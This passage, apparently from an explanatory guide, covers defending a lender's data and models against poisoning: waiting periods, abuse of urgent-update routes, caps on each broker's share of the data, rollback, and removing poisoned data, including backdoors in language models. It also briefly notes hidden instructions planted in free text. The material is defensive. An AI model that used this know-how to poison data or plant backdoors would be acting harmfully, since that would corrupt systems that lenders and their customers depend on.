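A company can set different waits for different uses of its data. The lender could use new data for simple lookups soon after it arrives but wait longer before training on it, because a mistake in training affects every later applicant.

A lender's software could show a loan officer a firm's new address on the day it arrives, labelled as unchecked. It could also show a new turnover figure straight away, but the lender should ask for independent evidence before relying on that figure to approve a £60,000 loan. Free text should stay in quarantine because it may contain hidden instructions. Repayment records for training can wait for weeks, since they already took months to arrive.

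Corrections also need a shorter wait. If Companies House removes a fraudster from a firm's list of directors and the lender holds the update back for a week, the assistant may send him confidential documents in the meantime. Dependabot similarly exempts security fixes from its three-day wait.

An attacker will try to use the fast path. Readers commenting on Brockmeier's article pointed out that a malicious maintainer could use an emergency route to avoid the wait, and that anyone can report a supposed security flaw. The lender should therefore not let a broker mark its own updates as urgent. It could instead check a correction against the Companies House record and apply it at once if they match.

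Limiting each supplier's influence reduces the harm from bad data that is still undetected when the waiting period ends. In the earlier example of 1,000 joinery loans with a 10% default rate, a broker who added 1,000 invented loans could halve the estimated default rate. If the lender let no broker supply more than 5% of the training records for a trade, the broker could add only 52 invented loans, and the estimate would fall to 9.5%.

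The limit must apply to the whole training set, not only to each new batch, or a broker could build up a large share over time. The drawback is that the lender would have to discard or give less weight to honest records from its largest brokers.

### Rolling back and removing bad data

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the data or the model, makes a shorter wait less risky because the lender can react quickly if it finds a problem later. Retraining takes time, and the poisoned model would normally stay in use until its replacement is ready. The lender can switch to a saved older model at once, although that model won't reflect recent changes.

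The evidence that rollback improves results is mixed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that could retrain a model, alert staff or roll back to an older version. On all five data streams with known changes, it retrained less often before the first change than a simpler system did. But its overall results were at least as good as the simpler system's on only one of the five.

The lender also has to know which version of its model is clean. After a break-in, it can go back to the last one trained before the intruder arrived. But if someone has been slowly poisoning the data for a year, last month's model is almost as bad as this month's, and a clean one may be too old to be useful. The lender would then have to remove the bad data and train a new model.

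The cost of that depends on where the bad data ended up.

| Where the bad data is | How to remove its effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that an assistant searches | Delete them, along with any copies | Checking which answers relied on them |
| The lender's risk model | Retrain without the suspect records | An extra training run and new tests |
| A language model's fine-tuning data | Return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat the process with clean data | Another fine-tuning run and new safety tests |
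| A language model's pretraining data | Train again from the last saved version that had not yet learned from the bad data | Up to the entire training run, plus all later training |

If the poisoned data was used in pretraining, there may be no clean saved version to return to. Developers normally mix documents from different sources, so a few hundred poisoned ones could be spread through the whole run, and the model may have learned from the first of them near the beginning. Further training on clean data takes less compute than starting over but, as described earlier, may not completely remove a backdoor.

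Partition voting can greatly reduce the computing needed to remove bad data. If the lender keeps each broker's records within one of 50 equal parts, it has to retrain only one of the 50 models when a broker turns out to be dishonest, which takes about 2% of the computing needed to retrain them all. With a single model, it would have to repeat the whole training run.

L, the expected loss from using a batch immediately, should include these costs. A developer about to pretrain a large language model therefore has a stronger reason to wait than a company adding a page to a searchable collection, as long as someone uses the extra time to check the data.
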